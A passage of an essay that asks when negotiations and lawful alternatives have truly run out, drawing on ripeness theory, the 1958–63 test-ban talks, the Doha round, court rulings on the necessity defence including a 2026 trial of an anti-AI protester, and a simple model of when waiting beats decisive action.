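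The theory would be circular if we called a moment ripe only because an agreement followed. Zartman reasonably argues that researchers can avoid this by looking for the stalemate and the way out separately from the result. But leaders who privately despair of winning have good reason to hide it, so outsiders may learn only from memoirs that a moment was ripe. Zartman also accepts that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will come.

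Zartman's ripeness theory implies that a race to build a dangerous technology will be hard to stop by negotiation. A government that thinks it is winning has no hurting stalemate to escape. A catastrophe that kills everyone comes too late to prompt talks, though a smaller disaster or a narrow escape might. But according to a GSDRC summary of one of Zartman's later articles, unripeness should not be an excuse for inaction. Outsiders can try to ripen the conflict, or make themselves an indispensable channel for later talks. So there may still be peaceful work to do even when governments aren't ready to agree.

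According to the University of Cambridge, *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations*, edited by Amrita Narlikar, tests six possible explanations for deadlock: a party may prefer its alternative to any agreement, uncertainty may cause mistrust, power may be evenly balanced, an institution may be badly designed, the parties may disagree about fairness, or domestic pressures may constrain them. The most common cause was a balance of power, followed closely by domestic pressure. Narlikar argues that talks rarely revive unless someone has worked out what stopped them. If the cause is a balance of power, building a coalition may help, and it is sometimes easier to work around the most divisive issue and settle less emotional ones first.

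Narlikar says that evenly matched parties often reach deadlock, while Zartman says that a deadlock between parties who can't beat each other leads them to settle. Both can be right, because not every deadlock hurts the parties enough to make them settle. If each side can live comfortably without an agreement, an even balance may preserve the deadlock for decades.

### Six questions

These legal rules and theories suggest six questions to ask about a negotiation that has stopped making progress.

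1. Was there a genuine offer? It must address the actual disagreement and propose something that the other side could accept. Protests and denunciations don't qualify.
2. Did anyone repeat the offer and vary it? A government that refuses a broad agreement may accept a narrower one, or the same one after an election.
3. Did those with the power to agree take part? If they refused to attend despite serious invitations, that is evidence too, but it is different from never having asked them.
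4. Is the obstacle lasting or contingent? A dispute between two particular leaders may end when one of them leaves office, whereas a conflict of interest between their countries probably won't.
5. What event could remove the obstacle? Possibilities include a change of government, a new method of verification, a military setback and a frightening accident.
6. Could that event happen, and an agreement follow and take effect, in the time left?

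If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the negotiation has not had a full trial. Someone could still argue that it is futile, but would need a strong reason. If all three answers are yes, the talks have failed only if nothing could plausibly remove the obstacle soon enough. The questions don't produce a score, and the last one requires estimating a probability, which people will do differently.

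The answer to Question 6 also depends on what the agreement is for. A treaty that slows a danger could be worth having even if it came too late to prevent all the harm, especially if it gave people time to negotiate a better one. So anyone answering the question should say which danger they mean and how much of it the agreement would need to avert.

### The test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on banning nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and soon all three suspended testing. The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but couldn't reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government suspected them of wanting to spy. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American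 U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. On 29 January 1962, after more than 300 meetings, the Geneva conference adjourned without a treaty.

By the six questions, the talks had only stalled that day, though many people would have called them a failure. The parties had exchanged genuine offers and varied them. Eisenhower had proposed in 1959 to start by banning tests in the atmosphere, and Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban without inspections in September 1961. The three governments at the table could agree to stop their own tests, although France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, was absent. The dispute over inspections looked lasting because it came from Soviet secrecy, but leaving underground tests out of the treaty was an obvious way around it. That required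 only Soviet leaders to change their minds, and no known deadline would have made such a change useless.

The change came eighteen months later, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both governments close to nuclear war. The crisis was the kind of narrow escape Zartman describes, though historians also stress the Soviet Union's worsening relations with China. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three powers signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect in October.

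Judging the nuclear test ban talks only by whether positions had changed would have led to a badly mistaken conclusion. The Soviet government rejected a test ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959 and 1961, and another version in August 1962, less than a year before it proposed one itself. Each refusal was a reason to lower one's estimate of the proposal's chances, but the three together didn't show that it was hopeless.

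Whether the talks succeeded depends on which danger one had in mind. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China refused to sign and later tested bombs in the atmosphere. It did little to slow the arms race, because the signatories moved their tests underground. The complete ban that the conference had set out to negotiate was not agreed until a 1996 treaty, which has never come into force. If averting the danger required a complete ban by the mid-1960s, someone who gave up on the talks in January 1962 would have been right.

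### The Doha round

World Trade Organization members launched a round of trade talks in Doha in November 2001, with a deadline of 1 January 2005. A ministerial meeting in Cancún broke down in September 2003. The talks missed the deadline, stopped for several months from July 2006, and broke down again in July 2008. In 2008 ministers had come close to agreement on most issues, but India and the United States could not agree on when developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from a surge of imports.

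In 2008 the obstacle to a deal in the Doha round seemed to depend on circumstances that could change, so the obvious verdict was that the round had stalled. Members had made serious offers many times, but they had varied the figures much more than the structure, since they were largely committed to agreeing on everything or nothing, and every member had to consent. The answer to the third question was also less clear than it seemed. The American law that guaranteed trade agreements a vote in Congress without amendments had expired in 2007, so the American negotiators could accept a deal in Geneva but could not promise that Congress would leave it intact.

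The University of Cambridge account names the rise of China, India and Brazil as a key reason for the breakdown, because their priorities differed from those of the United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan, which had once dominated trade relations. This obstacle was deeper and more lasting than the quarrel about farm tariffs, and no election was going to remove it. The stalemate also did not hurt enough to force a compromise, because countries went on trading under the existing rules and negotiated regional agreements with partners they found easier to deal with.

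In December 2011 ministers acknowledged an impasse and turned to parts of the agenda they might be able to settle separately. In 2013 they agreed to simplify customs procedures, and in 2015, at their meeting in Nairobi, they agreed to end export subsidies for farm goods. But at the Nairobi meeting they couldn't even agree to reaffirm the Doha mandate. By then it was reasonable to say that the round had failed as a single package. It is hard to name the exact day it failed, even with answers to the six questions. Those answers would have justified calling the round stalled in 2008 and failed in 2015, with several years in between when sensible people could disagree.

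Both negotiations got results by narrowing what they covered. That makes the second question more important than it may look, because talks that seem to have failed on the original terms may still succeed on narrower ones. The narrower agreement still has to be worth having, though. Simpler customs procedures help traders even if farm tariffs don't change. But if every project of a certain kind is dangerous, a treaty that covers only the ones that are easy to agree on may leave most of the danger in place.

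### The objection from hindsight

The questions are easy to apply to past negotiations because we know how they ended. A sceptic could say that nobody can tell failure from delay until the answer comes too late to be useful. The Doha round gives this objection some support. openDemocracy's *Gridlock* notes that eight successful rounds of trade talks had come before it, so in 2001 past experience pointed to success. Even after the breakdowns of the 2000s, a trade minister in 2008 could reasonably have expected an agreement, because the previous round had collapsed in Brussels in December 1990 and still produced one three years later.

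The objection shows that we can't be certain a negotiation has failed, but we can reasonably judge that it has without being certain. The judges in Armenia's case asked whether a settlement was realistic when Armenia sued, and Lazar, in his account of necessity, likewise judges defenders by the evidence they could have had. A judgment can be reasonable at the time and still turn out to be wrong. That risk is tolerable in a lawsuit, where a mistake leads at most to an unnecessary hearing. Decisive action might start a war, which is a reason to want much better evidence before taking it.

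The objection also relies too much on hindsight. The 1963 treaty shows that the talks of January 1962 could succeed, but not that they were likely to. Without the missile crisis, they might have dragged on until the governments lost interest. Acting on a mistaken belief that a negotiation has failed can also destroy the evidence that it could have succeeded. If somebody had taken decisive action in 1962 because they thought diplomacy had failed, the talks would probably have ended, and historians might now agree that they had been hopeless.

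A partial remedy is to answer the last two questions publicly before the events. An observer in January 1962 could have written that the talks would probably move if either side dropped underground tests from its demands, and could have put the chance of a treaty by the end of 1963 at, say, one in four. That forecast would have helped others see what to press for. If the events a forecaster names happen and the talks still don't move, the case that they have failed becomes stronger, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. We can also check whether people who declare that negotiations have failed have usually been right. One forecast proves little, since a treaty with a one-in-four chance will sometimes be signed, but we should give less weight to someone who has declared several negotiations failed when most of them later recovered.

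## How courts decide whether lawful alternatives have run out

People who break the law because they think peaceful efforts have failed may have to defend that judgment in a criminal court. They can plead necessity, which means admitting the act but arguing that they were trying to prevent a greater harm and had no reasonable lawful alternative. American judges disagree about when political protesters meet this last condition. One court has held that protesters always have an alternative because they can petition Congress, while another has held that such an appeal may not be a reasonable alternative if it has repeatedly failed.

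### The elements of the defence

The necessity defense traditionally covers cases such as a prisoner fleeing a burning jail or someone lost in the woods taking food from a cabin. *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes necessity as a one-time exception to a criminal law. Courts allow the exception because they assume the legislature would have made it if it had faced the same situation. For example, they assume that lawmakers who banned escape did not intend prisoners to stay in a burning jail.

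In that court, defendants must offer evidence that they chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their conduct to avert that harm directly, and had no legal alternative. If the evidence on any of these points is too weak, the judge can keep the defence from the jury.

These elements resemble the conditions for a just war. Choosing the lesser evil is a form of proportionality, expecting to avert the harm is much like having a prospect of success, and having no legal alternative is the law's version of last resort.

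### A tax office in Tucson

On 4 December 1989, thirty people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed simulated blood on the walls and carpets, and obstructed the office's work. A federal officer repeatedly ordered them to leave and then arrested those who stayed. A judge tried Gregory Schoon and two others without a jury. He accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider a necessity defense, because the harm was not immediate enough, the protest would not stop it, and they had legal alternatives.

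The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. It also held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law they are not protesting. The sit-ins at segregated lunch counters were direct, because the protesters were challenging the rule that kept them from sitting there. The Tucson protest was indirect, because the protesters did not object to the law against obstructing tax offices.

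The court gave three reasons. Congress had chosen the policy on El Salvador, so judges could not treat that policy as a harm. Obstructing a tax office could reduce the killing only if Congress then changed the policy, so the link between the crime and its purpose was too indirect. Finally, petitioning Congress is always an adequate alternative, because Congress can change its mind at any time.

On the last point, the judges were unusually candid about their own precedents. In *United States v. Dorrell* (1985), a protester who had trespassed on an air force base to oppose the MX nuclear missile argued before the same court that lobbying Congress was futile. The court replied that Dorrell was little different from many others whose "passionate beliefs are rejected by the will of the majority legitimately expressed". The judges in Schoon's case admitted that the court had not considered how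 likely the lobbying was to work. They said they would certainly have considered this for a prisoner fleeing a burning jail, who would not be expected to wait in the cell because someone might conceivably come to the rescue. In political cases, though, they accepted the bare possibility that Congress would change its mind as enough to count as a lawful alternative.

They had practical reasons for this difference. Trial judges were spending time on a defence that no federal court had ever accepted in such a case, and hearing it could draw them into questions that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. Keeping the defence nominally open might also lead protesters to break the law in the false hope of an acquittal. And the court suspected that defendants really wanted publicity for their cause. The third judge on the panel, Fernandez, agreed that Schoon should lose, and that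 future defendants of this kind probably would too, but thought the court's earlier decisions did not allow a blanket ban.

The rule has a serious defect when there is a deadline for preventing the harm. The judges chose not to rely on the imminence requirement because they accepted that an indirect protest could concern an imminent harm. On their reasoning, petitioning Congress remains an adequate alternative even if the harm will occur before Congress next meets. But a route is futile if it can't succeed in the time left. The ruling therefore has much the same effect as reading "last" literally, which sets a standard nobody can meet.

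### A railway line in Spokane

Reverend George Taylor had campaigned for years against climate change and the coal and oil trains that passed through Spokane, Washington. He voted for green candidates, wrote to both of the state's senators, visited government offices and delivered petitions. He also urged the city council to control coal dust and prevent oil spills, testified on railway issues, and worked on a local initiative to regulate the trains. On 29 September 2016, after these efforts had achieved little, he protested on the railway's tracks and refused to leave. He had told the company beforehand and chosen a time when no trains were due, and his protest delayed work at the rail yard for 45 minutes. Prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train.

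The trial judge heard evidence from a climate scientist, an expert on transport accidents and a scholar of nonviolent protest, and then allowed Taylor to plead necessity. A higher court reversed that decision. A divided appeals court upheld the reversal, reasoning that people always have reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying a constitutional law.

The Washington Supreme Court rejected this in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). It gave the example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. The trespass law is constitutional, and the hiker could have lobbied earlier for a snowstorm exemption, but that would not have been a reasonable alternative. Washington's version of the defence requires that "no reasonable legal alternative existed", and the court reasoned that an alternative must be effective to be reasonable. A defendant does not need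 to have exhausted every remedy.

The court quoted a test, which dates back to a 1982 federal case, that gives defendants three ways to show that no reasonable alternative remained. They can show that they tried the alternative, that the danger left too little time for it, or that "a history of futile attempts" had shown its supposed benefits to be illusory. In one earlier state case, a defendant who feared for his life after a shooting had neither called the police nor shown that calling them would be futile, so the defence failed. In another, the defendant had called the police, but that was an adequate response by itself, so it was unreasonable to break the law as well. In *State v. Ward* (2019), by contrast, a defendant described more than forty years in environmental movements, most of whose efforts had failed, and the appeals court held that a jury should decide whether any reasonable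 alternative was left.

This test is close to the distinction between failed and futile routes. A defendant who tried an alternative without success claims that it failed, and one who had no time to try it claims that it was futile. But the second police case shows that trying an alternative is not enough, because it may be working when the defendant abandons it.

The ruling decided only that a jury could hear Taylor's defence; it did not acquit him. At that stage, judges have to interpret the evidence as favourably to the defendant as they can. At trial, Taylor would still have to prove every element of the defence on the balance of probabilities. Justice Gordon McCloud's partial dissent concerns whether Taylor could have had one of the lower-court judges replaced, and it expressly leaves the necessity question undecided.

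Taylor's impressive record is evidence mainly about one campaigner. He asked many officials for help and did not get what he wanted, but a larger campaign, a different council or a narrower request might have succeeded. A route can also have a history of futile attempts when it has only stalled, as the test-ban talks had in January 1962.

### Measuring only one side

Neither court held the protest and its lawful alternatives to the same standard. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the Tucson protest was unlikely to achieve its aim because it could work only if Congress changed its mind. A petition to Congress has the same limitation, but the judges called petitioning adequate no matter how unlikely it was to succeed.

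The Washington Supreme Court made the opposite mistake. It required lawful alternatives to be effective, but Taylor had to show only that he was trying to reduce harm through the protest. A 45-minute stoppage at one railway yard surely had no measurable effect on the climate. The scholar of nonviolence had testified that civil disobedience can protect the environment when other means have failed, and sometimes it probably does. But it usually does so by persuading officials, which the letters and petitions were also meant to do.

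Lazar's account of necessity suggests a fairer comparison. Most protesters can lobby and blockade at the same time, so we should ask what the blockade adds. If the danger is human extinction, even a tiny increase in the chance of a good law would outweigh a morning's inconvenience. The case for a mild protest therefore depends almost entirely on whether it makes the law more or less likely. It could do either, since blockades attract attention but also annoy people. For a severe act, the harm it inflicts matters much more, and so does good evidence about what lawful methods could still achieve.

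### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The first known attempt to use the necessity defence for a protest against AI came from Stop AI, a small San Francisco Bay Area group that wants a permanent international ban on developing the technology. On Saturday 22 February 2025, its members locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED. Guido Reichstadter, one of the protesters, said they had a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to their lives.

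According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told the group that they were on private property and could continue the protest if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. The sidewalk was a good lawful alternative if the aim was to be seen and heard. Protesting there would not have closed OpenAI, but locking the doors of an empty office didn't do so either.

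Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties and one of the group's lead organisers, became its first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity but did not yet have permission. The defence had also subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently to testify about the danger, but a judge had quashed the subpoena. The defendants admitted what they had done and told KQED they were going to trial to raise awareness. That fits the federal judges' suspicion about publicity in 1991, although a defendant can want publicity and still have a sound defence.

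Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business, because of what Mishaan called First Amendment issues. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines and fees through 128 hours of community service.

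The public record does not establish whether the judge instructed the jury on necessity. Neither the prosecutor's announcement nor the Gazetteer SF report of the sentence mentions the defence. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, states that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. This suggests that they considered the question, but the article is a secondhand account.

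Russell's appearance doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge can admit evidence for another purpose, or hear it and then decide that it is too weak to support the instruction. He may not even have told the jury about extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that, a few weeks earlier, a federal judge had barred him from discussing such scenarios before the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In another protest trial in the San Francisco court, over the war in Gaza, Local News Matters reports that two defendants testified that they believed necessity justified what they had done, but a judge can hear such testimony without accepting that the law allows the defence.

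The guilty verdict is not evidence about whether lawful alternatives had run out, because the jurors never had to decide that question if the judge withheld the defence.

### California's test

The ruling in Schoon's case does not bind California's state courts when they apply the state's version of the defence. Under the state's standard jury instruction, defendants must prove it more likely than not that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil and had no adequate legal alternative. They must also show that they did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, that they believed the act was necessary, that a reasonable person would have believed the same, and that they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

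"Adequate" raises the same question as "reasonable" does in Washington, since an alternative with almost no chance of working is hardly adequate. The word "emergency" is another obstacle. KQED reports that before a court hearing in November 2025, Kaufmyn said the group saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. That would be very soon for a catastrophe of this size, but it leaves far more time to act than a fire or a snowstorm does, and enough to try many lawful alternatives.

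Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes another California protester, whose necessity defence failed on appeal. But the defendant had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that the planned conduct was lawful, and the court held that the jury should have heard a defence of honest mistake about the law. Such a mistake can reduce a defendant's guilt, but it has no bearing on whether the alternatives had run out. Similarly, we might blame someone less if they sincerely but wrongly believed that every cooperative route was exhausted, but their belief wouldn't make their actions permissible.

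A lawsuit is another possible lawful alternative to blocking a company's doors, though it may be a weak one. Lawyers were cautious when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raised the question of whether anyone could sue to stop AI before a disaster. Someone who relies on the lawyers' caution should still explain which lawsuit they considered and why it would fail.

### From the blockade to City Hall

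At the press conference where Stop AI announced her sentence, Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its attention from company executives to San Francisco's legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she told Gazetteer SF. She hoped to convince all the city's supervisors, especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she had known for years.

Kaufmyn's later lobbying of city supervisors does not by itself refute her defence. A court must consider which alternatives existed in February 2025, and a route can open after an act, perhaps partly because of it. Campaigners may also lobby with little hope of success because they prefer it to another jail sentence. City supervisors cannot impose the international ban that the group wants. At most, they could pass local measures or support a wider campaign.

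Even so, the new strategy counts against a claim that lawful routes were exhausted in early 2025. Kaufmyn already knew one of the supervisors, and the group could have asked for a meeting without the blockade. A defendant in her position would have to show either that the group had asked without success, as Taylor did, or that a later change had made asking worthwhile. The group's two press conferences also drew only about 20 people each, so Walzer's remark about movements that have failed to mobilise their own side may apply.

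Whether lawful alternatives had run out also depends on which danger Kaufmyn meant to avert. In a jail interview that introduces Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she warned that AI may kill everyone, but also spoke of surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and war. Lawmakers could address several of these harms, for example with privacy laws and unemployment benefits, without settling whether superintelligence is possible. A claim that lawful alternatives have run out therefore has to be made separately for each harm.

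### Law and morality

Even if the judge instructed Kaufmyn's jury on necessity, the verdict wouldn't show whether the jurors thought she had a lawful alternative, because jurors give no reasons. They might have convicted her because they saw no emergency, or because they decided a reasonable person would not have thought a blockade necessary. An acquittal would have been just as hard to interpret, since jurors sometimes acquit defendants simply because they admire them.

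Some of the reasons judges have for refusing the defence are also not moral reasons. A court may be sensible to avoid ruling on nuclear weapons or foreign policy, and to spare trial judges a long argument that will almost certainly fail, but neither reason bears on whether it is right for a protester to enter the tax office. Where a protester stands trial also makes a large legal difference, though it has no moral significance. Washington State is in the Ninth Circuit, so if Taylor had broken a similar federal law as part of a protest against a policy of Congress, a federal judge in Spokane would have had to exclude the defence that the state's own court allowed.

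Courts offer a useful model for examining the claim that lawful alternatives have run out. Taylor had to name the alternatives he had tried, and the prosecution could challenge the evidence for each. Courts also treat the size of the danger and the lack of alternatives as separate questions, while campaigners often treat them as one. Kaufmyn, for example, told reporters that extinction might be one to three years away, asked them to imagine believing this, and said, "what would you do?" The answer depends on what else a person could do, which evidence about the danger cannot establish.

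Many people who share the fear evidently don't think it settles the matter. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. One protester Pho met had been on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters for ten days. Advocates can be sincere despite this gap, since they may think lawful methods are still the best way to reduce an extreme danger, or they may simply fear prison.

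### When a legislature has not acted

Campaigners against superintelligence say that lawmakers know of a grave danger from private companies and do nothing about it. Neither court faced quite that situation, because Schoon and Dorrell opposed things that the government was doing. The Ninth Circuit refused to count the policy on El Salvador as a harm because Congress had decided on it. This argument is much weaker when Congress has never voted on an issue, because it has not ranked the values at stake and a court has no decision to defer to. If a legislature did debate a ban on superintelligence and vote it down, protesters should take that choice seriously.

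But inaction also makes it harder to show that lawful alternatives have run out, because lawmakers who have not rejected a proposal may still accept it. The judges in Schoon's case were right that failing to persuade a majority is different from having no way to persuade it, but they were wrong not to consider whether Congress could act in time. That is a question of fact, and evidence such as hostile votes, the legislative calendar and the speed of the technology can help answer it.

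The ruling in Taylor's case therefore suits legislative inaction better, if we amend it. We should examine the efforts of everyone who has pressed for legislation, not just those of the person who wants to break the law. We should also ask whether legislation could still take effect in time to prevent the harm, and whether the unlawful act would be any more likely to prevent it. For anything much more serious than a brief trespass, the evidence should be far stronger than the minimum a defendant needs to put the question to a jury.

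Lawmakers may also know little about the danger. Connor Leahy, who briefs them for the advocacy group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these issues, and are often very concerned when they do. Leahy has an interest in presenting lobbying as worthwhile, and concern in a meeting may not lead to a vote. But if he is even roughly right, many of the people who could pass a law had not yet heard the case for one eighteen months after Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors, so their silence could hardly count as a refusal.

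## When waiting costs the chance to act

A treaty that needs three years is futile if the chance to act will be gone in two, however well the talks are going. A route is harder to judge when nobody knows whether the agreement or the danger will come first. Such a route has only stalled, but an actor who waits for it risks having no chance left to act if it fails. Whether a stalled route is too slow depends on the deadline, how likely the talks are to succeed, and how much good the action would do.

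### Imminence and the last window

A harm is imminent if it will happen soon. The last window of opportunity is the last period in which someone can still prevent it. Suppose a dam will burst in the spring floods, and the only road to its sluice gates closes with the first snow in November. In October the flood is half a year away, but the last window is about to close. If a bath will overflow in a minute, the harm is imminent, but someone standing at the tap can wait for most of that minute before turning it off.

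The law of self-defence has traditionally required an imminent threat. In 1837 British forces crossed into New York State, seized the *Caroline*, a ship that Canadian rebels were using, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Two centuries earlier, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued that someone who uncovers a plot may not kill the plotter if there might be another way out, because delay usually gives time for other remedies and for lucky accidents.

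Michael Schmitt (2003), a specialist in the law of war, argued in the Michigan Journal of International Law that modern weapons have made this rule too strict, because a state that waits until an attack is about to begin may be unable to stop it. He would ask instead whether the state acted in its last window of opportunity. A government may have to strike a terrorist group long before a planned attack, because it is unlikely to find the group again. A weak state may act sooner than a strong one against the same threat, because waiting puts it at greater risk.

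Schmitt's test allows earlier action than the old rule, but its other conditions are strict. The attack must be almost certain, the attacker must be irrevocably committed to it, and the defender must be sure beyond reasonable doubt that peaceful measures would fail. Someone who proposes decisive action against an AI project can usually argue only that the last chance to act is passing. AI companies don't intend to attack anyone, and they can still abandon a project. The nearest equivalent to a committed attacker would be a project that will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. Some researchers believe this about projects to build superintelligence, but many others dispute it.

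Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 raised the question of whether the last-window test had been met. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later for a sixth round of talks. In *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt found that either side could be argued. Iran might soon have put a weapon underground, out of reach, and Israel had concluded that Iran would never give up its programme. But the planned meeting suggested that the United States still saw some hope of a deal.

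The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states that have endorsed it, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have opposed any widening of self-defence. The more important objection is that the test has no clear limits. In 2022, when Schmitt rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, the test required an enemy already capable of attacking. For Iran, Schmitt thought it reasonable to count a capability the enemy would probably acquire in the near term. Heller asks whether the near term means a week, a month or a year, and predicts that states will make honest mistakes and, more often, use the test as a pretext.

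The Iraq war supports the worry about mistakes. In the 2003 article, Schmitt stated as fact that Saddam Hussein's government had kept secretly developing weapons of mass destruction after 1991. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

Two weeks after the strike, Schmitt conceded in *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025) that the test reinterprets the traditional right. But Schmitt thinks it would be wrong to make a state wait while its window to act closes. In the dam case, it would be absurd to wait for the floods just because they are not yet imminent. Heller's objection is still a good reason not to treat a closing window as enough to justify force. A closing window means a state may lose its chance to act by waiting, but it doesn't show that the alternatives have gone or that the danger is real.

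### A model of waiting

Suppose an actor can take decisive action now, or wait for one period, say six months, to see whether cooperation succeeds. We can value the outcomes from 0 (catastrophe) to 1 (safety with no losses).

Acting now is worth: e − c

Waiting is worth: s × g + (1 − s) × [w × (e − c) + (1 − w) × b]

- e is the chance of avoiding the catastrophe if the actor acts, and c is the harm that the action does.
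- s is the chance that cooperation succeeds during the period, and g is the value if it does.
- w is the chance that the window stays open if cooperation doesn't succeed, and b is the value if the window closes.

An actor who waits gets g if cooperation succeeds. If cooperation fails while the window is still open, the actor can act then and get the same e − c as before. If cooperation fails and the window has closed, the actor gets b, which is above zero because the catastrophe might never happen.

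As an invented example, let g = 0.9, e = 0.5, c = 0.1, b = 0.2 and s = 0.05, so that cooperation has only a one-in-twenty chance of success. Acting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. If w is 0.95, waiting is worth about 0.42, so the actor should wait. If w is 0.7, waiting is worth about 0.37, so the actor should act now. The two options are equally good when w is about 0.87, which means the window has about a 13 per cent chance of closing.

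It may seem surprising that a 5 per cent chance of cooperation can be worth waiting for. The reason becomes clearer if we write A for e − c and rearrange the formulas. Waiting is better whenever

s × (g − A) > (1 − s) × (1 − w) × (A − b)

The left side is the expected gain from cooperation. The right side is the expected loss from missing the chance to act, which is small if the window will probably stay open. With w at 0.95, a 2 per cent chance of cooperation would be enough to justify waiting, but with w at 0.7, the chance would have to be about 11 per cent.

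Considering only one period also understates the value of waiting. If the same chances recurred every six months, with w at 0.95, an actor who kept waiting could expect about 0.56 instead of 0.42, because cooperation would be slightly more likely than not to arrive before the window closed. But real chances change, and a negotiation that has made no progress in ten rounds probably has a worse chance in the eleventh.

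Suppose that the actor has overrated the action, and e is actually 0.3. Acting is then worth only 0.20 and waiting is worth 0.235, whatever the value of w. The window no longer matters because acting is worth no more than missing the chance to act. But with w at 0.7, an actor who still believes that e is 0.5 will conclude that there is no time left for talks. An actor that overrates its own plan can thus conclude that cooperative routes are exhausted when they aren't, even if it judges the talks correctly.

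This mistake is easy to make about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme at all. China and the United States could strike each other's data centres, but both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Protesters can block an office with little downside, but this may barely change the odds, in which case e is close to b and they lose almost nothing by waiting. This also limits Schmitt's point that the weak may act sooner. A weak actor may well lose its chance to act earlier, but its action is also less likely to work.

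The value of b is just as open to dispute. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that, on many sets of assumptions, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. Someone who agreed would give b a much higher value, and if b is at least e − c, nothing is lost when the window closes.

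The value of waiting depends on who waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a different model, in which a laboratory can pause its own work. Another month's pause is worthwhile if the safety gained exceeds the risk the laboratory is exposed to during that month, and at the model's starting values the gain is about fifty times that risk. Outside critics who wait while the laboratory keeps working don't get this benefit.

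### When acting damages later cooperation

Decisive action can make other people less willing to cooperate afterwards, which matters if the action fails or only delays the danger. The model so far leaves this out, but we can include it by subtracting a further term, d, wherever e − c appears. If d is 0.1, acting is worth 0.30 instead of 0.40, and the break-even value of w falls from about 0.87 to about 0.68. At w = 0.7, where acting had been clearly better, waiting is now very slightly better.

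Iran offers some mixed evidence of how large this loss might be. Before the Israeli strike, President Trump said he didn't want Israel to attack because it "would blow it", meaning the talks. Afterwards he suggested that the talks had been hopeless. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after the Israeli strike, and Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes a new American campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The two governments signed a memorandum in mid-June, but within weeks Iran was attacking commercial ships, the United States was striking Iranian targets, and Trump had declared the ceasefire over.

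The memorandum shows that force does not always end negotiation, and nobody can know whether the meeting planned for 15 June 2025 would have achieved anything. But the strike in the "last window" did not resolve the dispute, since the United States went back to war with Iran eight months later. An actor who expects one strike to remove a danger should therefore consider what happens if the strike only postpones it. The survivors would then need an agreement even more, and might find it harder to get one.

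### Forecasts as deadlines

For AI, people usually estimate how long the chance to act will last from forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human experts. These forecasts have shifted a lot, both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records how two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have changed their estimates of when there would be an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. They define AGI roughly as AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

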